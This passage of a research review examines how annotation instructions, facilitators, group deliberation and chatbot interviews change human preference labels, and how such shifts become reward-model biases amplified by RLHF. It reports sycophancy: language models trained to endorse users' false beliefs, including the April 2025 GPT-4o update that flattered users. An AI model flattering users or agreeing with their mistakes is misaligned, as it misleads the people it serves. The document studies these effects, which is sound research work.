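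The experiment varied the order and layout of the task but kept the definitions the same, so it can't show how much rewording an instruction would change a choice between two chatbot answers. But it shows that two labs could give annotators the same written definitions and still collect noticeably different labels.

### Guidance for each pair of answers

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test with preference data. They had people check existing preference pairs with three levels of support, then trained a reward model on the labels from each level. At the first level, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. At the second, they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, what a good answer should offer, and how to judge that particular pair.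 The third level added a strict protocol and outside tools. Annotators had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code, but they still made the final decision.

| Support | Reward model's average benchmark score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

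This study comes closer to the central question than most because it traces the effect of guidance from human judgments to a reward model. But the same annotators worked at all three levels, each time on a different set of pairs, so the researchers did not randomise who received which guidance. They matched the sets by type of task, objectivity and controversy, and checked them by training a reward model on each set beforehand. The models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points.

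The notes and guidelines improved the score by 0.7 points over the bare view, barely more than the initial difference between the sets. The full protocol added another 2.1 points, which is harder to attribute to the data. Much of that gain may come from the tools. Annotators who look up a date or run a program learn new facts about the answer, which they wouldn't get from a guideline's suggestions about what to value.

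A language model wrote the guidelines used at the second level. If an annotator follows a guideline to prefer cautious answers, the label is partly AI feedback, even though a person chose it. The comparison includes only average benchmark scores, so it is unclear whether any level made the reward model favour caution, length or some other feature.

### When guidance makes people agree

Developers often revise their instructions until annotators agree. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) did this while building *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for reward models that judge answers about images. They hired experts, three of whom judged each item. In pilot rounds, some experts marked answers down over points that no one could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told them to concentrate on "major errors and omissions".

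Before the revisions, all three experts agreed 61% of the time on whether an answer was correct, compared with 75% afterwards. The rate of what the researchers call "non-disagreement" about which answer was better rose from 63% to 75%. The researchers compared successive rounds without random assignment, so practice may also have contributed to these increases.

The new instruction probably reduced noise, but it may also have shifted the labels. Suppose one answer states that the liquid is oil, and the other says only that the floor is wet. An expert following the old instructions might have penalised the first answer for guessing. Under the new ones, the guess is too minor to count, but the second answer's vagueness might count as an omission. Over thousands of pairs, such judgements could favour detailed and confident answers. Yasunaga and colleagues had good reasons for the rule, but we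 can't tell from the rise in agreement whether it had this side effect.

In some cases a rise in agreement mostly measures how well people can follow an answer key. In *DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled messages from groups of people solving chess puzzles together. They recorded what each message did in the conversation, whether the speaker hedged, and whether a similar message from an AI helper would be useful. These labels describe the messages rather than express preferences, though the last requires a fair amount of personal judgment.

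During training, 12 annotators labelled 34 messages, then revised their labels after seeing a set of reference labels. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. Zhu and colleagues warn that the second figure measures "responsiveness after candidates viewed it" and should not be read as independent agreement. An annotator could reach 100% by copying the reference labels without understanding them.

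The researchers later had 12 of the 107 conversations labelled again independently and compared the two sets of labels, which helps to separate learning from copying. The table measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Label | Before seeing the reference | After seeing it and revising | Later independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
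| What the message does | 0.554 | 0.916 | 0.715 |
| Whether the speaker hedges | 0.570 | 0.894 | 0.923 |
| Whether it would be useful from an AI | 0.357 | 0.842 | 0.610 |

The last column isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it covers different messages and compares annotators with each other instead of with the reference. Still, the pattern is plausible. Words such as "maybe" and "I think" count as hedges, and annotators could apply that simple test to new conversations. For the other two labels, roughly half of the apparent improvement disappeared once annotators could no longer see the answers.

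When agreement carries over to new material, annotators may also be copying the taste of whoever wrote the reference labels. This hardly matters for hedging, but labeling one chatbot answer "better" depends on someone's view of how to weigh accuracy against warmth. In the van experiment, too, people trained on partial return followed the rule while only partly agreeing with it. Showing that guidance can produce agreement doesn't establish whether that agreement is worth pursuing.

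### What annotators believe about the AI

Instructions also include background information, such as what the system can do and what will happen to the labels. In the randomised driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, people who had seen the car drive well favoured caution less than those who had seen it crash. Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the chance that the crash viewer is more cautious exceeds the chance of the reverse by 31 percentage points.

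Dandekar and colleagues also checked whether the videos had changed what people thought of the car. Before comparing any clips, participants wrote down which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 rated these comments for how safe they made the car sound, and comments from people who had seen crashes scored lower. This supports the idea that beliefs about the car's ability affected the choices. The evidence is weaker because only 146 of 259 participants passed the quality checks, which took place after the videos, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

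How this applies to chatbots is less clear, because a chatbot's answer is already complete, whereas a car has to repeat a risky manoeuvre on a real road. Beliefs about a model's ability should matter most when annotators can't check the answer themselves. For instance, an annotator who has heard that a model invents sources may distrust an answer full of citations that might otherwise impress them. These beliefs may also matter for AI agents, because the choice between a quick, risky plan and a slow, careful one depends on how reliably the agent will carry it out.

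The researchers recommend telling annotators about the current system's known limitations and showing them its typical behaviour. In their view, this becomes manipulation if the examples are unrepresentative. A lab that showed only a model's best answers could raise annotators' confidence and collect bolder preferences without stating anything false.

In the instructions, the researchers told every group that the purpose was to improve a self-driving car, so that people would treat their choices as lessons for the car and not just as ratings of the clips. Because every group knew they were training an AI, the experiment did not test whether knowing this matters.

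Experiments published in 2024 by the psychologist Lauren Treiman and colleagues suggest that knowing their decisions will train an AI can change how people behave. Participants decided whether to accept or reject proposed splits of a sum of money, and some learned that their decisions would train an AI to propose splits. Those participants rejected unfair offers more often, apparently to teach the AI to be fair. They kept doing so in a later session, after hearing that their decisions would no longer train anything.

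Annotators who compare chatbot answers could behave similarly. Someone who finds chatbots too timid might choose the blunter of two answers, even when the gentler one suits the question better, hoping to make chatbots less timid in general. Because the label doesn't record this motive, training would treat the choice as evidence that the blunter answer was better for that question. If many annotators shared the same complaint, the reward model could learn to favour bluntness more than any of them wanted.

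## Does a live facilitator or group discussion change what people prefer?

Written instructions give every reader the same guidance, whereas in live help another person or a chatbot can respond to the individual by correcting a misunderstanding, asking for reasons or arguing back.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned annotators to work with or without live help and then trained a reward model on each group's labels. In the delivery-van experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a reward model on each group's labels, but they varied the training annotators received before the task, not the help they received during it. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues gave annotators written notes and tools rather than a live facilitator.

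Evidence from crowd work, surveys and political deliberation shows that live help can change people's answers, and that a facilitator who takes sides can shift those answers in a chosen direction. It doesn't show how often this happens when people compare chatbot responses, or how much of the change a reward model would learn.

### Four kinds of live help

The imaginary project about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets could offer annotators any of these:

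| Kind of help | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about the task | A supervisor explains that "better" means better for the patient, not better written |
| Probing a person's reasons | A facilitator asks why the annotator likes the short answer and whether anything else matters |
| Discussion among annotators | Three people who disagree about a pair talk it over, then label it again |
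| A chatbot interview | A language model asks what the annotator values in medical advice and writes a summary to approve |

An annotator might switch from the short answer to the long one after one of these conversations for several reasons. They may have misread the question at first, or learned something new from the conversation, such as that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. They may also have disliked being the only one who disagreed, or assumed that the facilitator knew best.

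The reason an annotator's preference changed affects their later labels. An annotator who has learned a fact about ibuprofen will probably use it when judging the next pair alone, while one who gave in to a group may go back to choosing short answers.

Even answers to simple questions about the task can convey a preference. In InstructGPT's shared chat room, one reply about how to treat a rude but accurate answer could have influenced many people's labels at once.

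### Annotators who discuss and relabel

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) recruited 316 crowd workers to discuss labels they disagreed about. Some decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place, using a written definition. Others decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, which has no agreed definition.

Workers first labelled ten items alone. The software then put them in groups of three, with one dissenter on each disputed item, for two rounds of text chat. Afterwards each worker chose a final label or called the item "irresolvable", without seeing the others' final choices.

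Two smaller comparison groups reconsidered their labels without discussion. The 26 people in one group first saw how others had voted, while the 24 in the other just looked again. On the 25 sentences with known answers, workers who had discussed the items became significantly more accurate and did better than both comparison groups, neither of which detectably improved. This suggests that the discussion helped, not just the second look or seeing how others had voted.

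The researchers also looked for groupthink. When a group began two against one, the majority view won about half the time, and they conclude that their design discouraged people from following the majority. But the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, and we have no reason to expect an even split when nobody feels pressure. The payment scheme also rewarded agreement. Workers could earn an extra 50 cents per item only if everyone in the group gave the correct answer, so one holdout could cost the others the bonus.

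Groups were more likely to agree, and to agree on the correct answer, when one member wrote much more than another. With factual sentences, the person who understood the definition may have done most of the explaining. On matters of taste, the same pattern could mean the most talkative person's preferences spread to the rest of the group.

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired workers who disagreed and had them argue by instant message. On 23 hard sentences about where people had lived, the 38 workers who did this improved their accuracy by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Another 12 workers, who only read someone else's written argument, improved by 6.8 points. Each discussion took a worker 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument. In a word-association puzzle, discussion raised the accuracy of 12 workers from 66.7% to 98.8%, though there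 was no comparison group.

Chen and colleagues then read the transcripts to find out why people had changed their answers:

| Reason for the change | Sentences | Word puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned more about the task's rules | 18% | 17% |
| Agreed on the meaning of something in the question | 3% | 28% |
| Was convinced by an argument | 79% | 55% |

So most of the changes came from persuasion, not from clearing up a misunderstanding. The transcripts can't show whether anyone privately disagreed but gave in to finish sooner, and none of the three categories would cover this.

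Persuasion worked well here because both tasks had correct answers. In the sentence task, workers could win an argument by citing a rule, as their training had taught them to do. If one chatbot answer is kinder and the other more thorough, there may be no such rule, and discussion could favour whichever quality is easier to argue for.

Workers also explicitly reused reasoning from earlier discussions, in 16% of the sentence discussions and 10% of the word-puzzle discussions that ended in the right answer. If annotators pass on arguments about what makes a chatbot answer good, one person's opinion could push labels in the same direction on many pairs of answers that person never saw.

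### When the facilitator has an opinion

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) is the most direct test of a facilitator's influence. The 107 students in a Yale politics course discussed their course requirements in 24 small groups, then voted on them in a binding secret ballot. The students didn't know they were in an experiment.

The researchers randomly assigned each moderator either a neutral script or one that included three short statements in favour of one option. Moderators with an assigned opinion also nodded when students agreed with it and shook their heads when students didn't.

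In groups with neutral moderators, 83% of students voted for three short papers and 17% for one short and one long paper. When moderators argued for the option with the long paper, its support rose by 20.5 percentage points. If these votes had been preference labels, a Bradley–Terry model would have given the three short papers a reward 1.59 higher than the alternative under neutral moderators, and 0.51 higher under moderators who argued for the alternative. In a second vote, on exams, moderators who argued for the unpopular option reduced support for the popular one by about 20 percentage points. Moderators who argued for an already popular option had little room to increase its support, and their effects were statistically weak or undetectable.

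The secret ballot makes it less likely that students were only trying to please the moderator. But each script combined an opinion with an argument for it, so we can't tell whether students deferred to the moderator's opinion or were persuaded by a good point they hadn't considered. As in the van experiments, the analysis treats related responses as independent (here, those from students in the same group), so it probably understates the uncertainty.

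Spada and Vreeland review earlier experiments that suggest when moderators matter. Fulwider found in 2005 that people were more likely to change their opinions in groups with a moderator than in those without one. Farrar and colleagues found in 2009 that participants held similar policy views after discussions with active and passive moderators when neither expressed an opinion. In Park's laboratory experiments from 2012, moderators were more persuasive when participants thought the moderators had more expertise. A nurse who helps annotators with drug interactions might therefore also influence their views on tone, where nursing expertise is less relevant.

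Survey interviewers can affect answers even when they aren't trying to persuade anyone. In *Be Wary of Those Who Ask*, Di Maio and Fiala randomly paired interviewers with respondents in Uganda. The choice of interviewer made little difference to the answers to many questions, but it could account for over 30% of the variation in answers about political preferences. This suggests that a facilitator is more likely to influence judgments of taste or values than factual checks.

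If many facilitators lean in different directions, their influences may partly cancel out. But if there are only one or two, or if one person handles all the medical questions, the reward model can learn their leanings.

### Opinions before and after deliberation

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, provide balanced briefing material, arrange small-group discussions and expert panels, and then repeat the survey. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two large online polls run in collaboration with Meta. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants who deliberated and 1,094 randomly assigned controls who only answered the two surveys.

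The researchers measured how much deliberation reshuffled opinions. They took every pair of participants and checked whether the one who gave a higher score before the event still gave a higher score afterwards. Kendall's τ summarises the result:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in reverse order

For the typical question in 2023, τ was 0.327 among people who deliberated and 0.385 among controls. So about 34% of pairs changed order after deliberation, compared with 31% among controls, who answered the survey again without deliberating. In the 2022 poll, about the metaverse, the figures were 38% and 35%.

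Deliberation increased the reshuffling on almost every question, but most of the reshuffling happened without it. A lab that compared labels before and after facilitation without a control group could credit the facilitator with changes that would have happened anyway.

Kendall's τ also misses a shift of the whole group in one direction, which is the kind of change that matters most for a reward model. If every participant raised their score by two points, their order would stay the same and τ would be 1. The two polls are therefore good evidence that deliberation rearranges opinions, but τ can't show whether deliberation favours a particular view. It also can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing material and expert panels.

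Deliberation also seems to help people form opinions. In the 2023 poll, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among people who deliberated, but barely changed among controls. If discussion does the same for annotators who have no real opinion, it could replace their guesses with considered judgments. Those judgments would also depend more on what the discussion covered.

Data from a third event, with 617 participants at US colleges, may help explain why people change their minds. Goyal and colleagues used language models to rate 6,232 statements from the discussions. Each extra point of support for a proposal in a group's discussion (on a 0–2 scale) was associated with a 1.6-point rise in the group's opinion of it (on a 0–10 scale). Among people who said nothing about the proposal, the rise was 1.2 points. The association was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes,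 but not when they introduced new ideas.

That is some evidence against the view that people change their minds mainly because they hear something new. But this event had no control group, and participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then expressed their new views in the discussion.

Discussion can also push choices in a consistent direction. In the laboratory experiment in *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 participants decided in groups how to divide real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Deliberation consistently moved the allocations towards benchmarks of fairness. People may have realised that they cared about fairness, or they may have found selfishness hard to defend aloud. Annotators who have to justify their labels to others might similarly favour answers that are easy to defend, such as cautious ones, though this experiment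 didn't test that.

### A chatbot that asks about values

A language model can interview far more people than a human facilitator. In the pilot study for *AInterviewer* (2026), people gave equally relevant and specific answers to human and AI interviewers, but the AI asked more questions and collected more text. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that AI-led interviews brought out considerations that a thorough standard survey had missed, and that people responded in different styles by text and by voice. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviews research on automated surveys which suggests that people may be franker about sensitive subjects when no human is asking.

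These results cover what people say in an interview but not whether the interview changed their views. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) makes the related point that researchers have mostly evaluated the output of automated interviews and paid less attention to the interviewer's behavior.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used interviews to decide what an AI model should aim for. They recruited 500 people to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and answered GPT-4's questions about what the chatbot should consider when replying.

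If a participant answered with a rule or slogan, GPT-4 followed up with a question about the good thing the rule protected, a personal experience, or a role model. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to in that situation, which the participant could edit until satisfied.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants judged whether the person had become wiser. The researchers used these judgments to link 85 values into a "moral graph" that records which values participants considered wiser in each context.

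GPT-4 could have influenced the result at both stages. The interview steered people away from rules, so someone who thinks obeying a religious rule is what matters may have had trouble recording that view. The researchers also designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

For comparison, the researchers ran two deliberations on pol.is, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Participants rated the moral graph process higher than pol.is on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy, and 89.1% felt well represented by the moral graph process.

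High ratings don't show that people held these values before the interview, because an interviewer could change people's minds and still leave them satisfied. In Wu's experiment, people readily defended chatbot answers they had rejected. The project shows that people endorse what the interview produces, but it can't show whether the interview changed their preferences, because Klingefjord and colleagues had no group that labelled chatbot answers without an interview. They also left training a model on the graph to later work.

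### A reward model built from a conversation

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a separate reward model for each participant. In their first study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas.

Participants first commented on a few varied examples. They then responded to GPT-3.5's guesses about which features they were using to decide, and to its suggestions of others they might consider. Next, they commented on examples that were hard for the model to judge. GPT-3.5 judged new examples with the whole conversation as its prompt, so the "reward model" was a language model with no further training on the participant's labels.

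The main comparison was with a version that had the participant's comments on examples but no reflective dialogue. The researchers also trained small neural networks on ordinary labels. The table shows how often each method matched participants' own judgments. For the farming study, the figures are averages of accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behaviour.

| Method | Farming game | Car dilemmas |
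|---|---|---|
| Comments and reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Comments without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| A network for each person, trained on 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection improved the prompted model in both studies, though the second result was borderline significant. Ordinary labels did much better on the car dilemmas, where participants agreed with each other more.

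Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, so the dialogue may also have changed their preferences. Suppose a participant at first cares only whether the character stays on its own land. GPT-3.5 suggests that picking up rubbish might matter too, and the participant agrees and considers both when labelling the test examples. A model that has read the dialogue will predict those labels better, partly because GPT-3.5 suggested one of the criteria.

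Some participants changed their criteria. In interviews after the farming study, several said the alternatives had led them to reconsider what they meant by respect. Seven of the 21 also repeated the first stage of the dialogue, a step meant for people whose view had changed. They may have come to understand their own values better, or simply adopted a suggestion that sounded sensible. Measuring how much the dialogue changed the labels would have required a randomly chosen group that labelled the same examples without it.

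## When does a change in labels become a bias in the reward model?

Screens, questions, instructions and facilitators can all change labels, but these changes don't all affect a reward model in the same way. We can use the Bradley–Terry model to work out which ones become part of the learned reward.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, proved that the best-fitting reward exactly reproduces the preferences behind the labels, apart from an added constant, if annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, any two outputs can come up for comparison, and the supply of labels is unlimited. In a simulation with an artificial annotator whose preference for numbers peaked near −2.5 and 2.5, a small neural network recovered both peaks from 32,768 comparisons.

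The proof doesn't depend on where the preferences came from. If a protocol changes labels in a way that still fits the formula, the reward model learns the changed preferences as accurately as it would have learned the original ones.

### Random flips shrink score differences

Suppose annotators press the wrong button on a fraction f of pairs, whatever the answers contain. If a share p of them would have chosen A, the share recorded for A is

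p′ = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p)

If p is 80% and f is 10%, p′ is 74%. The learned score difference is the log-odds of p′, ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Without the slips, it would have been 1.39.

| Share preferring A | Share recorded with 10% flips | Score difference without flips | Score difference with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 |

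A still beats B in every row, and would at any flip rate below 50%. But the strongest preference in the table loses 38% of its score difference, while the weakest loses about 20%. With 10% flips, even a unanimous preference becomes 90 to 10, so no score difference can exceed 2.20. An error that nearly everyone would reject therefore counts somewhat less relative to a small style flaw than it did in people's judgments.

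Flipped labels also no longer fit the formula exactly. If A beats B 74% of the time and B beats C 74% of the time, the formula predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, but the flipped labels give 85%. A model fitted to many pairs can therefore only match their rates approximately.

Annotators' slips don't add a preference for any feature if they are equally common everywhere. If annotators slip more often on technical questions, score differences shrink more there, and the finished model is rewarded less for accuracy on those questions.

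### Decisiveness rescales the scores

Some guidance makes people more certain of choices they would have leaned towards anyway. For example, a checklist might double the log-odds of each choice without changing the relative weight of any consideration. A 60% preference would become 69%, and an 80% preference would become 94%. The reward model would then learn 2r instead of r.

Labs can produce nearly the same effect without guiding anyone. If three people judge each pair and training uses only the majority vote, an 80% preference becomes 90% and a 60% preference becomes 65%. Both score differences grow by about half, although nobody's opinion has changed.

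Rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change which answer scores highest, so best-of-N picks the same one. Rescaling does matter in reinforcement learning, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A lab that notices this can correct it by adjusting the penalty.

A similar worry applies to graded labels, since people might click "much better" under one protocol and "slightly better" under another. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on clean and corrupted versions of the graded labels from HelpSteer2. Moving every label one step up or down the scale left the average RewardBench score at 0.846, against 0.843 with clean labels. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered it to 0.757, and replacing all of them lowered it to 0.532, close to guessing.

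By the definitions used here, the one-step changes that Afsharrad and colleagues call "systematic shift noise" are label noise, not a systematic shift, because each label was equally likely to move in either direction. The result suggests that small random errors in stated strength hardly matter. It doesn't show what happens when a protocol makes everyone exaggerate, or moves every label one step towards the longer answer.

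### Favouring a visible feature adds a term

Now suppose a protocol makes annotators lean towards long answers. Let z be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and suppose that when two answers are equally good, people choose the long one 60% of the time. The lean is worth β = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and for any pair

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B) + β(z(A) − z(B))]))

Someone whose true reward was r + βz would give exactly these labels, so the reward model learns r + βz. More labels from the same protocol won't remove β, and a test set from that protocol contains it too.

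An answer that 80% of people would prefer on its merits now wins 86% of the time if it is the longer of the two and 73% if it is the shorter. A shorter answer that 55% would prefer on its merits now loses more often than it wins.

Because length is a matter of degree, the model may also extend a length bonus to differences that annotators never compared. If most pairs differ by about 100 words, it may learn to add 0.41 to the reward for each extra 100. An answer with 300 extra words would then get a bonus of 1.22, enough to beat an equally good one 77% of the time.

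A habit of choosing the left-hand answer can't add a term like this if the software places answers at random, because the usual reward model never receives an answer's position on the screen. Suppose the habit is also worth 0.41. The answer that 80% prefer wins 86% of the time on the left and 73% on the right, which averages 79%. The learned difference is 1.34 instead of 1.39, a slight shrinkage like that from random flips. (A judge model that reads both answers in one prompt could learn the habit, because it does receive the order.)

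The same goes for an annotator's bad mood or a slow afternoon. These can change many labels, but they don't correspond to any difference between the texts of the two answers. Length, caution, warmth, formatting and agreement with the user are features of the text, so if a protocol favours any of them, the reward model can learn to favour it too.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu found that participants often failed to notice that a choice had been swapped, and also tested how much label corruption a reward model can tolerate. The experiments used the HH-RLHF dataset, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, chosen at random, and trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

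Wu measured signal by the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred test answer outscored the rejected one. The margin halved at 16.3% flipped labels in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger. By the flip formula, a score difference should halve at 25% flips at the latest, and at about 22% for an 80% preference. The smaller model fits this, but the larger model's margin halved at a higher flip rate than predicted, and it's unclear why. Wu read both figures off fitted curves, and the scores may not have settled because each model trained for only one pass through the data. The models also differ in architecture, so size may not explain the gap between them.

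Accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. Shrinkage would produce such small drops, since accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. But with 10% of labels flipped, the reward model reversed its ranking of 11.3% of the test pairs, and nearly as many of those reversals corrected an error as introduced one. Some of the reversals might also occur between two models trained on the same clean labels.

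*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found, on several datasets, that label flips changed a reward model's confidence well before they damaged its performance.

Wu then flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Flipping the small-margin pairs did more harm. Perhaps a flipped label on a large-margin pair contradicts so many other labels that training largely overrides it, while a flip on a small-margin pair contradicts few. This matters for protocol design because a protocol is also most likely to change the labels on small-margin pairs.

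Best-of-N selection showed the effect on outputs. With clean labels, picking the highest-scoring answer raised a separate "gold" measure of quality by 0.335. With 50% of labels flipped, it raised that measure by almost nothing, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as N grew. Those scores would rise even if they were meaningless, because the highest of 16 scores tends to exceed the highest of four.

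All of these flips were artificial rather than the result of a screen or instruction, and they favoured no feature, so the experiments measure tolerance for noise. However, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 at 10% flips and 0.29 at 30%, which suggests that noise isn't entirely neutral. Length is easy to detect, and a model may rely on it more when noise obscures subtler signs of quality.

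### Flips that follow a feature

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) provide the closest comparison of random and systematic label flips. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF using DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. The model's own probabilities imply a score for each answer, so we can still check how often the preferred answer scores higher. They flipped labels at random in one version, and in another they chose which pairs to flip by length so that the data favoured shorter answers. They also tried Dr.DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels.

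| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr.DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

With 10% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO lost one point of accuracy when the flips were random and nearly 12 when they depended on length. The exact size of that gap may not be reliable, because accuracy recovered slightly at 20% and Cho and colleagues report only one figure for each condition. But length-based flips did more damage than random ones in every row of their table, under both methods.

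Dr.DPO performed well with 10% of labels flipped, but its accuracy fell below 50% as the rate rose, so it ranked more pairs wrongly than rightly. A method built to discount occasional errors may have trouble when the errors are consistent enough to look like a preference. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same rate, and that performance fell steeply only at high rates. But the results on length suggest that the noise rate is a poor guide to the harm when the flips share a direction.

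These flips were also artificial. A real protocol would probably change labels mostly on close pairs, so its effect on accuracy could be smaller at the same flip rate, and harder to detect.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A β of 0.41 corresponds to a mild 60–40 lean. The finished language model can end up with a much stronger one. In the idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

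new probability ∝ old probability × e^(s × score)

Here, s is the strength of the optimisation, which rises as the penalty for moving away from the starting model falls. Suppose the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, all of the same quality, and the reward model scores long answers 0.41 higher.

| Optimisation strength s | Share of long answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
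| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

At s = 1, the language model reproduces the annotators' split. When s is greater than 1, it exaggerates the split, so the model almost always produces the kind of response that only a slight majority of annotators prefer.

A small bias can have an even larger effect under best-of-N, because best-of-N uses only the ranking. If four answers are otherwise tied and each is equally likely to be long or short, the highest-scoring answer is long 94% of the time for any β above zero. In practice, answers also differ in quality, and those differences can outweigh the bias.

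Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the weight e^(s × score) among the starting model's own answers. Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's stated belief even when it is false, is one such behaviour. The starting model's answers also have to vary. If it almost never endorses a false belief, training has very little sycophancy to amplify.

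They then worked backwards to the labels, considering only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. The vote on each pair can be converted to log-odds and then averaged across pairs. If the labels fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the sign of that average determines which kind of answer earns the higher average reward.

Counting how often agreeing answers win can give the wrong sign for the difference in average reward. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so grovelling that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections. Very light optimisation would reduce agreement a little, but stronger optimisation would increase it, because the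 grovelling answers drop out and the mild ones score above the corrections.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such a tilt is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing replies received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N produced more sycophantic answers on those prompts and fewer on the rest.

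The direction of the reward gap predicted which way behaviour moved. The evidence that annotators caused the gap is weaker, because nobody varied the labels. The two sets of replies also came from different instructions, one of which told the model to support the user, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly have been responding to an encouraging style. They also didn't control for length.

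They do suggest a conjecture about protocols. People who judge replies to their own prompts may believe a mistake in the prompt, and so prefer the reply that agrees with it. If that is right, labels from the prompt's author should produce more sycophantic reward models than labels from someone else. This is worth testing because PRISM participants judged replies to their own prompts, as do chatbot users who click thumbs up or down.

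### Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company published a longer account in May.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. User feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

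A small change in weights could be enough to switch training from discouraging agreement to encouraging it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives an agreeable reply −0.2 and the thumbs signal gives it +0.41. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the total is −0.08 and training discourages agreement. If the primary signal has 60%, the total is +0.04 and training encourages it. In either case, optimisation then amplifies the effect.

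The case is weaker evidence about thumbs data than people sometimes assume. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI published no comparison with and without the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown.

Testing did not stop the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users, which drew on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give better ratings to answers that agree with them, a trial based on those ratings will favour agreement too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model.

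### Biases that were there before the labels

A reward model's preference, such as one for caution or agreement, may come from the language model it was built on rather than from annotators.

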